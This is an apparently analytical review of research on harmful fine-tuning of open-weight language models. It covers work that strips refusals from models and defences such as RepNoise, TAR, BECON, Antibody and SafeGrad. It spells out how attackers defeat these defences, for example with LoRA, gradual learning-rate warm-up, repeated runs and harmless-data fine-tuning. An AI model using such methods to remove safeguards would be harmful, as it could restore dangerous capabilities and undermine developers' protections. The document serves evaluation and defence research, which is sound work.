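If an attacker can always remove a model's refusals, its remaining abilities matter more than its tendency to refuse. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measure the safety gap, which they define as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

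They estimate that capability by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. The second is its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose harmless questions cover knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Suppose that both answer 5% of dangerous requests before the attack and 95% afterwards:

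| | Accuracy | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Large model | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The compliance figures here are illustrative, but the pattern matches what Dombrowski and colleagues found. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, but after their refusals were removed, larger models scored higher. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would see almost no sign that its larger models were more dangerous. The researchers found the same trend in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, but they say more model families would need to be tested to establish a general rule.

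The comparison is more informative than the absolute scores. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test, so a model that guessed every answer but complied with every request would score about 0.25. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also assumes that a model would be as accurate on the requests it refuses as on those it answers. Dombrowski and colleagues call the result a proxy and chose it partly because a benchmark of real weapons questions with expert answers would be dangerous to publish.

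Their results also cast doubt on the claim that fine-tuning leaves a model's abilities intact. Training on 51 harmful examples barely affected multiple-choice accuracy, but ratings of the models' written answers to harmless trivia questions usually fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Larger models lost less. Refusal ablation caused no comparable loss. The 2023 papers relied heavily on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which would have missed this kind of damage. BadLlama did not necessarily suffer it, since human graders found its harmful answers fairly helpful.

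Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Gade and colleagues had asked developers to assess that risk almost two years earlier.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

A month later, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss after running such a test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much stronger attacker than the one with $200. This attacker has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

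OpenAI researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0% while its general abilities held up. Two years after the Llama 2 experiments, fine-tuning could still remove an open-weight model's refusals. The researchers then went beyond the 2023 work by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

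The extra training helped substantially in biology. Part of the gain came from ending refusals, which had given the released model a score of zero on one test. The attacked model also learned to use a web browser more effectively. Even so, it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's biology tests, by one point, and was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, it performed about as well as o3.

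The hacking results were much weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 security puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Neither the trained model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so anti-refusal training had no hidden abilities to uncover.

OpenAI had set a threshold, called High, for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and a corresponding threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the attacked versions and concluded that they did not reach High in either area, which helped justify the release.

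This is a far better test than counting refusals in the finished product, but "worst case" overstates what it measures. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was small and incomplete, that their tools were basic, and that further training on biology texts might have added knowledge. A later attacker may also have better methods. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, though the team that ran it had unusually good resources.

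The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. OpenAI gave gpt-oss the extra training but tested the other models mostly as published, so the study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Even with this advantage, gpt-oss scored only slightly higher on most of the biology tests.

### Measuring each release against the last

A more basic weakness of relative comparisons is that they can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open-weight model is two points more capable than the best existing one on some dangerous task, no single release looks important, but ten of them add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk too.

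The problem persists in 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of Inkling's worst-case abilities, alongside ordinary safety tests and checks by four outside organisations. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It acknowledges that matching existing models is not enough, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

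Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, want to require worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before any release of frontier weights. They also recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the developer can't add protection after release. For borderline cases they favour release in stages, which lets a developer change its mind until it publishes the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners, then offering wider access through an API, and publishing the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

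They also think the largest models are harder to misuse, because altering and running them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. The memory requirements support this, since even at 4 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes, or seven 80-gigabyte GPUs, just to hold its weights, and training needs more. But one capable team is enough to remove the safeguards, and as Tse and colleagues point out, that team can then publish the altered model for everyone else.

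## Tests for defences built into released weights

Since one capable team can publish an altered model for everyone, a developer that releases weights needs safeguards that are hard to remove. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a released model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had tested the idea on a tiny classifier in their work on self-destructing models. In 2024 several groups tested it on chat models, and their results depended heavily on how hard they attacked their own defences.

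### Four conditions for an immunized model

In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues proposed a definition of a successful defence in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. It assumes an attacker who has plenty of harmful data but can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch. With open weights, the attacker can also change the model's architecture and the training loss. The definition also covers fine-tuning APIs, where the defender controls the attacker's access to the model.

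Resistance, the central condition, requires that harmful fine-tuning fail or at least take more resources than the attacker has. Stability requires that the defended model perform about as well as the original on ordinary tasks. Without the stability condition, a developer could meet the resistance condition by releasing a ruined model.

Generalization means the defence works against harmful examples the developer never saw. In the easier test, the developer and the attacker use different examples of the same kind, such as toxic comments. In the harder one, the developer builds the defence using toxic comments and the attacker trains the model on harmful questions and answers.

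The last condition, trainability, requires that honest users can still fine-tune the model on harmless data in about the usual number of steps. Rosati and colleagues made it optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune would still be protected from attackers. But they expect that people with no bad intentions would then try to break the defence to make the model useful to them.

### Every step or a fixed budget

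Resistance comes in two strengths. Strong resistance requires

f(M\*\_θ[t], D_harmful) ≤ φ for every training step t.

M\* is the defended model, θ[t] its weights after t steps of the attack, and D_harmful the harmful data. The function f measures harmfulness, for example with a classifier, and φ is the highest value the defender will accept. Weak resistance requires harmfulness to stay at or below φ only up to some number of steps, and the defender tries to make that number exceed the attacker's budget.

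Suppose φ is 0.10 and a defended model scores 0.04 after 100 steps, 0.08 after 1,000 and 0.60 after 3,000. It has weak resistance against an attacker limited to 1,000 steps, but not strong resistance. Suppose another model reaches 0.30 at step 200 and drops back to 0.05 by step 1,000 because the long training has destroyed its ability to answer anything. It would pass a test at the end of the run but fail the formula's criterion, which is the right result because an attacker would keep the copy saved at step 200. *TamperTest*, a later testing framework, also evaluates the model throughout the run.

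No experiment can establish strong resistance, because an attacker could always train for longer than the experiment did. Rosati and colleagues suggest that mathematical guarantees or cryptographic locks on the weights might achieve it. The defences that researchers have tested on language models offer weak resistance at best, so any claim that one works needs to specify the attacker's budget.

Under the guidelines that accompany the conditions, researchers should try learning rates from too low to teach the model anything up to high enough to ruin it, with as many examples and epochs as possible. They should also design attacks using knowledge of how the defence works. Rosati and colleagues recommend setting the threshold φ to the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A looser threshold would accept any model that ends up less harmful than an undefended one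 after the same attack, but they don't think meeting that threshold should count as a defence.

### Representation Noising

Three months later, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, put forward a defence of their own, usually shortened to RepNoise. They started from the evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place, where fine-tuning can easily recover them. Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into a list of numbers, called a representation. RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful text look like random noise at every layer, so that later fine-tuning has little to build on. The training minimises

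L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent.

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which protects the model's useful abilities. The second measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. The third is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training makes those answers less likely. The weights α and β balance the terms.

For the main test, the researchers defended the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and then attacked it with BeaverTails, a large public set of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. They trained the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples for one epoch at three learning rates. The larger attack took 1,250 steps at the batch size of 8 given in the paper. A classifier then scored answers to other BeaverTails questions on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0.05 before the attack.

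| Learning rate | 1,000 examples: undefended | 1,000 examples: RepNoise | 10,000 examples: undefended | 10,000 examples: RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

These attacks used far more data than those of 2023. Rosati and colleagues had first tried a 100-example attack with the settings from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, which raised Llama 2's score only from 0.04 to 0.06. They had to use BeaverTails examples because the original harmful data was private, which may explain the difference.

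The other methods did much worse under the same attacks. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection. Vaccine, a 2024 defence for fine-tuning services, had been tested by its makers on mixtures of ordinary and harmful data. Here it held the score down only in the mildest of the six attacks, and the score reached 0.70 or more in the other five. The researchers also trained a network starting from random weights, the baseline for judging self-destructing models. After 10,000 examples it scored 0.82 to 0.86, higher than the attacked Llama 2, because it had learned to imitate the harmful text, so random weights are a poor baseline when a classifier judges the answers.

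RepNoise did well on the other three conditions, at least in the main tests. Scores on seven ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than 0.02. The defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original model did. When the researchers left a category of harm out of the defence and then attacked the model with it, the score never rose above 0.14.

### Where RepNoise failed in its authors' own tests

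The defence did worse in some tests reported in the appendices. It broke at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 examples, where the score reached 0.74, and when the attacker made two passes through the 10,000 examples at 8 × 10⁻⁵ or above. The outcome also depended on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. With seed 17, the model withstood three passes at 8 × 10⁻⁵, but with seed 7 it failed after one. Rosati and colleagues reported their main results with seed 42, which they say they had not optimised, and gave the sensitivity to seeds as their reason for not averaging over several.

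Changing the harmful data was even more effective. Rosati and colleagues took 100 questions from HEx-PHI, the test set from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, wrote harmful answers with an attacked model, and trained the defended model on them for 25 epochs. The score rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 when they ran the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. At a batch size of 64, the new attack took only 50 updates, yet it succeeded where 1,250 updates on familiar data had failed. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defence brought the score down to 0.01. That is encouraging, but few developers will know what data an attacker will use.

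Some of the side effects look larger than the paper suggests. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share of full answers fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because the model began to give partial refusals. Benign fine-tuning on Alpaca also raised the GPT-4 judge's average score, on a 1-to-5 scale, more for the defended model (from 1.16 to 2.13) than for the undefended one (from 1.02 to 1.68). This contradicts Rosati and colleagues' claim that RepNoise defends against such fine-tuning.

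### TAR and its 28 attacks

In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its main purpose is to keep a model from giving out knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A second version protects refusals, but its reported benefit was marginal. The main version succeeds if the model scores no better than random guessing, about 25%, on WMDP, the test that Dombrowski and colleagues also used.

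TAR first pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. It then simulates attackers, as self-destructing models did, and minimises

L = α E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + β L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and E is an average over many such attacks. In the biology version, L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions of the next token are very uncertain. L_retain is the ordinary loss on harmless text. Calculating the gradient exactly would require tracing the effect of each starting weight through every step of the attack. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applying the gradient from the attacked model directly to the original one.

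Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, far more than Rosati and colleagues had used. They concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the tests they considered. But many of the attacks were similar. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology version trained on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both largely broke the defence.

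The headline result was an average over all 28, which can hide such a failure. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is

(26 × 25% + 2 × 70%) ÷ 28 ≈ 28%,

which looks like near-perfect protection. An attacker would choose one of the two that work, and LoRA is hardly an exotic choice.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues first posted their study in December 2024 and presented a revised version at ICLR in 2025. Four of them, including Xiangyu Qi and Peter Henderson, had worked on the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The group repeated the published attacks, with small changes, on the defended models that the two teams had released. They stayed within each team's threat model, so their attacks used only fine-tuning.

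| Change to the test | Defence | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training data, run five times, take the worst run | RepNoise, at the two higher learning rates | Harmfulness 0.10–0.13 | Almost as high as the undefended Llama 2-Chat |
| The same | TAR, second release | About 25% on WMDP biology in two attacks, about 45% in a third | Over 60% in all three |
| Ask in the model's chat format and read the whole answer | TAR, first release | About 25% | Over 45% |
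| Add the usual start-of-text marker to the question | TAR, first release | 24.0% | 39.8% |

For comparison, Llama 3 scored about 71% on the biology questions before TAR.

Rosati and colleagues' code fed the attack data to the model in a fixed order, so every run with the same settings gave the same result. With shuffling off, Qi, Wei and colleagues reproduced the published RepNoise scores, so the original figures were accurate but came from a single lucky run. Judging a defence by the worst of five runs is harsh but fair, because someone who holds the weights can train five copies, test them all and keep the one that works. Five runs of an attack this small still take little compute.

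Test results also depended on the training software. The attack originally used to test RepNoise calculated its loss on every token, including the question and the padding that brings short examples up to length, so some of the training was of no use to an attacker. When Qi, Wei and colleagues switched to a widely used training program and calculated the loss only on the answer, the attack succeeded more consistently, and the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one.

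They also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test set had appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack, although Rosati and colleagues had described the test questions as unseen. The main rerun used the same overlapping sets to keep the comparison close, so the overlap can't explain the difference in results.

TAR was also vulnerable to a change in the attacker's learning-rate schedule. In some of the attacks it had survived, the first few updates were very large and the loss rose sharply. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that these updates damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover the hazardous knowledge. They tested this by raising the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps instead of 30 and lowering it again afterwards. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack could always restore most of the model's accuracy, using the same number of steps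 and about the same amount of computing as the version that had sometimes failed. Gradual warm-up is a routine way to stabilise training, so a competent attacker might well use it without knowing anything about TAR.

### Harmless data brings the answers back

RepNoise and TAR both aimed to remove certain knowledge from a model. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested whether it was gone by training the models on data that didn't contain it. They reasoned that unrelated text should not bring back knowledge a model has really lost.

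Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. By the team's rough estimate, this took less than half the computation of the original 10,000-example attack. Training the TAR model on the biology text it was supposed to remain able to use largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions. The RepNoise result is more convincing, because general biology text may overlap with the test questions in ways that everyday instructions don't.

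Rosati and colleagues' own paper contains a hint of the same problem. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text using the model's internal activity, expecting it to do worse if RepNoise had removed the information. In the main paper it did significantly worse, but that experiment used an early version of RepNoise with β = 4, while the headline results came from a version with β = 0.001. When the researchers repeated the experiment with β = 0.001, the classifier's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the undefended model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The version that resisted attacks best therefore seems to have kept nearly all the information.

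### The defenders' replies and the second TAR model

Qi, Wei and colleagues discussed their tests with both teams and checked with them that the reruns followed the original methods. After Qi and Wei's team had evaluated the first TAR model, Tamirisa and colleagues released a second. They said biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the first model's ordinary abilities, so the training had partly protected the knowledge it was meant to suppress. At their request, the durability study used the second model for its main results.

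The new model fixed the fault that Qi, Wei and colleagues had identified, and its accuracy stayed near 25% when they asked the questions in chat format. It still failed against the repeated fine-tuning attacks. It had also become worse at harmless biology, and often produced nonsense when asked basic questions such as what microbiology is.

The damage went well beyond biology:

| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | With TAR, second release |
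|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests fully answered) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The drop in mathematics violates the stability condition. Awkward formatting alone doesn't explain it, because Qi, Wei and colleagues tried two prompt formats and reported the better score. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a safeguard against weapons knowledge made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, perhaps because the extra training had worn away its original refusals.

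The criticism applies less to the RepNoise paper, which had already listed the defence's sensitivity to seeds, learning rates and new data. Its abstract, though, still presents RepNoise as a defence that works even when attackers have the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues think a defence that protects only against accidental damage or a limited attacker would still be worth having, provided its makers state the limit. They compare it to a burglar-resistant safe, which might be rated to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

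### Condition numbers and slow learning

A different approach accepts that fine-tuning will eventually work and tries to slow it down. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, base theirs on the shape of the attacker's loss. One can picture the loss as a landscape in which training walks downhill. Its curvature is given by a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and the condition number compares the steepest curvature with the shallowest:

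κ = σ_max / σ_min.

When κ is close to 1, the landscape is a round bowl and gradient descent heads straight for the bottom. When κ is large, it is a long, narrow valley. Steps have to be small to avoid bouncing off the steep walls, and progress along the floor is slow. For a well-behaved loss and a fixed step size, a standard result says

‖w_t − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖w_0 − w\*‖²,

where w_0 is the attacker's starting point, w_t the position after t steps and w\* the best solution. With κ = 10, the right-hand side shrinks to about 0.003% of its starting value after 100 steps. With κ = 1,000, about 90% is left.

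Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if κ is much larger than it would be on the raw data for the harmful task, but no larger for the original task, and the model still performs well on the original task. They also show that immunization is impossible when the harmful and harmless data vary most and least in exactly the same directions. Both tasks use the same features, so in that case no set of features can make one task harder to learn and the other easier.

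This attacker is much weaker than the one in the 2023 experiments, because they keep the released network frozen and use gradient descent to train only a linear layer on top of it. The theory covers linear models, and the experiments add two kinds of image classifier but don't test language models or refusals. Even within the linear theory, the protection depends on the attacker's choice of method, because the harmful task is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution computable without gradient descent. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* had anticipated this kind of problem and recommended testing gradient-based defences against Newton's method, which uses the curvature to correct its steps.

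### Plateaus, tested against both kinds of attacker

In November 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and found a gap in the argument. The inequality above gives only an upper bound on the remaining distance. Even if that bound falls slowly, training can make fast progress if the harmful loss is steep near the released weights. Their method, BECON, therefore also tries to put the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

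To do this, BECON takes one trial step of length ρ in the direction that reduces the harmful loss L_H fastest. For a small step, the improvement is approximately

L_H(θ) − L_H(θ_trial) ≈ ρ ‖∇L_H(θ)‖,

so penalising the improvement flattens the slope. Other terms teach refusals and raise the condition number. Calculating the Hessian of a language model would be far too expensive, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and uses the largest and smallest gradients among them as a rough guide to curvature.

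Nguyen and colleagues first tested BECON in the fine-tuning API setting, where the attacker supplies 1,000 examples and the provider controls the training. The harmful ratio p is the share of those examples that are harmful, normally 20%. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier marks unsafe. On Llama 2 7B with school mathematics as the ordinary task, the harmful score was 23.94% with standard alignment and 3.72% with BECON. Mathematics accuracy also rose, from 10.90% to 15.43%. BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three ordinary tasks.

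Most of the reduction in the harmful score came from the plateau, which lowered the score to 10.40% when used alone. Raising the condition number alone lowered it only to 20.13%.

Next came an attacker with the weights, who trains on harmful data alone and chooses the settings. Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with RepNoise and TAR on Llama 2 7B, using LoRA. These are the harmful scores as the attacker trains for longer:

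| Epochs | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.63% | 13.02% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 50.64% | 16.31% | 3.43% |
| 20 | 54.51% | 15.74% | 27.47% |
| 50 | 55.08% | 43.35% | 50.21% |
| 75 | 55.79% | 53.51% | 50.50% |
| 100 | 54.94% | 55.79% | 52.50% |

If the defender's threshold were 5%, BECON would have weak resistance for 10 epochs and lose it by 20. RepNoise and TAR would fail from the start. TAR's result is not very surprising, since the TAR paper claimed little about how well it protects refusals.

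An attacker can get the same result faster by raising the learning rate. BECON's harmful score rose from 1.00% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to 34.33% at 5 × 10⁻⁵, much worse than RepNoise's 9.63%. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, all three defences scored between 52% and 55%, with BECON the highest. Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON continues to resist many of the stronger attacks, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The results better support their claims that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and that all three methods seem to share a limit.

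The training algorithm may be part of the reason. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, where a small gradient means a small step. The attacks used AdamW, a standard algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If all the gradients on a plateau are small, AdamW still takes steps of nearly normal length. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

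BECON did at least reduce the model's performance much less than TAR had. The model's MMLU score barely changed, though its score on a science test fell from 76.30% to 71.74%. After benign fine-tuning, it was more accurate than the original model on news classification and less accurate on mathematics.

The researchers also combined BECON with a method for suppressing knowledge, then tried to restore the model's ability to answer the WMDP biology questions. After training on 60 examples, accuracy rose to 36% with BECON and 63% without it. The difference is clear, but training on 60 examples is a very small attack compared with the thousand-step runs that had undone TAR.

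All of these tests cover only attackers who fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with less effort and without changing any weights.

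## How later papers test their defences

Many researchers who build defences for fine-tuning APIs test them on a file that mixes ordinary and harmful examples. By June 2026 this was common enough that *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* called it the traditional setting. Some researchers instead train on 100 harmful examples and no ordinary ones, as Qi and colleagues did in 2023. Tests also differ in their starting model, learning rate and judge.

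### The survey's method

The closest thing to a written standard for testing defences is the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. Tiansheng Huang and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology posted it in September 2024 and later revised it. Huang's group had already tested its own defences, including Vaccine, on mixed data.

An experiment of this kind needs three datasets. The alignment data pairs harmful questions with safe answers to teach the model to refuse. The harmful data pairs harmful questions with compliant answers. The ordinary data comes from the customer's task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. To simulate an attack, the researcher mixes harmful and ordinary examples in one training file at a chosen harmful ratio. Some defences also train on harmful examples, and the final test needs harmful questions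 too. Huang and colleagues want the attack, the defence and the test to use different examples, which was not the case for the RepNoise test set.

They recommend measuring the harmful score and fine-tune accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the customer's ordinary task after fine-tuning. They chose these names partly because other papers use so many different ones, including "attack success rate" for harm and "utility" or "helpfulness" for the ordinary task.

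The survey also gives practical advice, which its authors present as personal opinion. They think GPT-4 is the judge that reviewers are least likely to question, but it costs money, whereas an open moderation model is free. For training, they would choose reinforcement learning from human feedback first, full fine-tuning second and LoRA last. In their own experiments, however, they used the cheaper options, LoRA and a free moderation model.

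The right starting model depends on when a defence acts. Huang and colleagues distinguish defences that act in the alignment stage, before customers can fine-tune the model, from those that change the fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. *Surgery* (2026) uses the same three categories. A released chat model is convenient for testing a repair or a change to the fine-tuning, but outsiders don't know everything the developer did to it, so a defence might work only because of some unknown step. For an alignment-stage defence, Huang and colleagues recommend safety-training a base model oneself, since a provider would build the defence into that training.

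Even the survey that did most to spread the mixed-data test does not describe one standard recipe. It presents this fresh alignment mainly as the practice of the group that wrote it. Most of the work it cites, including RepNoise, TAR and the study by Qi and colleagues, starts from a released chat model.

In their example, they aligned the Llama 2 7B base model on 1,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 1,000 film-review and harmful examples at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. One reason they give for this rate is that it teaches the ordinary task without raising the harmful score much. It is therefore a sensible default for a provider, but it doesn't test a defence very hard.

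### Antibody and the freshly aligned model

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, kept most of this setup. Their defence has two parts. In the alignment stage they put the model on a plateau of the harmful loss, as BECON does. During fine-tuning they give each customer example a weight that depends on how the model would rather respond. For a prompt x and target answer y, the score is

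r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π(y_refuse | x)],

where π is the model's probability and y_refuse is a stock refusal. The example's weight is exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the batch, with τ controlling how sharply the weights differ. Suppose that τ = 1 and a batch holds one ordinary example with r = 2 and one harmful example with r = −1. The weights are then about 95% and 5%, so the harmful example has little influence.

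This works only while the model is still more likely to refuse than to comply. If some harmful examples get through, the model becomes more likely to give their answers, and the examples' weights grow. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also train the model during alignment to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update.

Their default attack trains on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, for 20 epochs in batches of 16. That makes 63 updates per epoch and 1,260 in all, compared with 50 when Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The default attack is longer than Qi and colleagues' but uses a smaller share of harmful examples and a fifth of the learning rate.

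These are the harmful scores for Llama 2 7B on four ordinary tasks. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during alignment so that it becomes more resistant to such shifts. Booster, also applied during alignment, simulates a harmful update and penalises how far it moves the model towards harmful behaviour. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety data during fine-tuning.

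| Ordinary task | No defence | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 36.29% | 44.16% | 22.94% | 14.31% | 1.48% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 34.57% | 39.73% | 20.93% | 15.88% | 1.24% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.94% | 23.60% | 5.86% | 9.06% | 1.24% |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 39.48% | 55.94% | 11.44% | 36.91% | 24.18% |

On the first three tasks Antibody is far ahead, and fine-tune accuracy is higher with it than with no defence. On AlpacaEval, however, its harmful score is more than twice Lisa's. Open-ended questions and answers resemble the harmful examples more than film-review labels do, which may make them harder to separate from those examples. The AlpacaEval run also lasted 100 epochs, so longer training could be the reason. Nguyen and colleagues used a single random seed for this run to save on judging costs, whereas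 they averaged three seeds in their default setting.

Vaccine did worse than no defence on three of the four tasks. Its own makers had tested it on the same kind of mixture, so the poor result suggests that a defence's reputation can depend on fairly small details of the setup, such as the ordinary task. With no defence and the same harmful ratio, switching from school mathematics to film reviews raised the harmful score by 12 points.

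### Mixed data on released chat models

Other researchers also mix harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, but they don't align the model themselves first. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from chat models that Google, Meta and Alibaba had already aligned. Its harmful examples come from the version of BeaverTails that Rosati and colleagues prepared, and normally make up 10% of a 1,000-example dataset.

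SafeGrad deals with training steps that help the customer's task at the expense of safety. It calculates one gradient on the customer's data, g_user, and another on a small set of safety examples, g_align. If their dot product is negative, following one would undo progress on the other, so SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align.

With g_user = (3, −2) and g_align = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The first component, which has nothing to do with safety, is unchanged. Yi and colleagues then add the safety gradient itself, which trains the fine-tuned model to match the original's full range of predictions on the safety examples, not just a stock refusal.

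On Gemma 3 4B with film reviews as the ordinary task, the harmful score was 51.0% without a defence and 3.9% with SafeGrad, while accuracy fell from 94.15% to 93.58%. With 25% harmful data, SafeGrad's harmful score was still only 4.2%, compared with 44.5% for Lisa. The two gradients hardly interacted on clean data and pointed further apart as the share of harmful data rose, which supports the diagnosis of conflicting gradients.

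*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) also uses released chat models and a 10% harmful ratio, but changes much of the rest of the setup. The fine-tuning file has 5,000 examples, the harmful ones come from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and the learning rate is 4 × 10⁻⁵. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, judges each answer with a yes or no.

The defence cleans the customer's file before training. It gives every example a weight and adjusts the weights to minimise

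(1 − λ) OT(P, Q) − λ OT(P, M).

P is the weighted customer data, Q a set of 50 trusted examples from the same task, and M a set of 5,000 harmful examples. OT, the optimal transport distance, measures how far one set of examples would have to move in the model's representation space to match another. The first term favours weights that bring the customer data closer to the trusted examples, and the second favours weights that move it further from the harmful ones. The method then discards the 20% of examples with the lowest weights and trains on the rest.

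With Llama 3.1 8B and SlimOrca, a collection of general instructions, the push-pull method lowered the harmful score from 42.6% to 19.7%. Discarding a random 20% of the examples lowered it to 36.0%, almost exactly as much as SEAL, a rival method that learns which examples to keep. On two mathematics datasets, random removal raised the harmful score. Since random removal leaves the proportion of harmful examples about the same, differences of a few points between methods in this test probably mean very little. The push-pull method's improvement is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it depends on the trusted examples. When the researchers replaced them with general safety data, the harmful score rose to 54.3%, worse than with no defence.

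### Safe LoRA and 100 harmful examples

The other family follows Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on the same 100 harmful examples and tested it with the same forbidden-use categories and GPT-4 judge. Pin-Yu Chen worked on both papers, which may explain how *Safe LoRA* could use harmful training data that Rosati and colleagues couldn't get.

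Safe LoRA repairs a model after fine-tuning and needs no extra data. For each layer it subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's, giving a matrix V that captures what Meta's chat and safety training changed. It then projects the customer's LoRA update ΔW with

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and compares CΔW with ΔW. If they point in sufficiently different directions, Safe LoRA uses CΔW for that layer. The idea is to keep only changes that fit with the original safety training.

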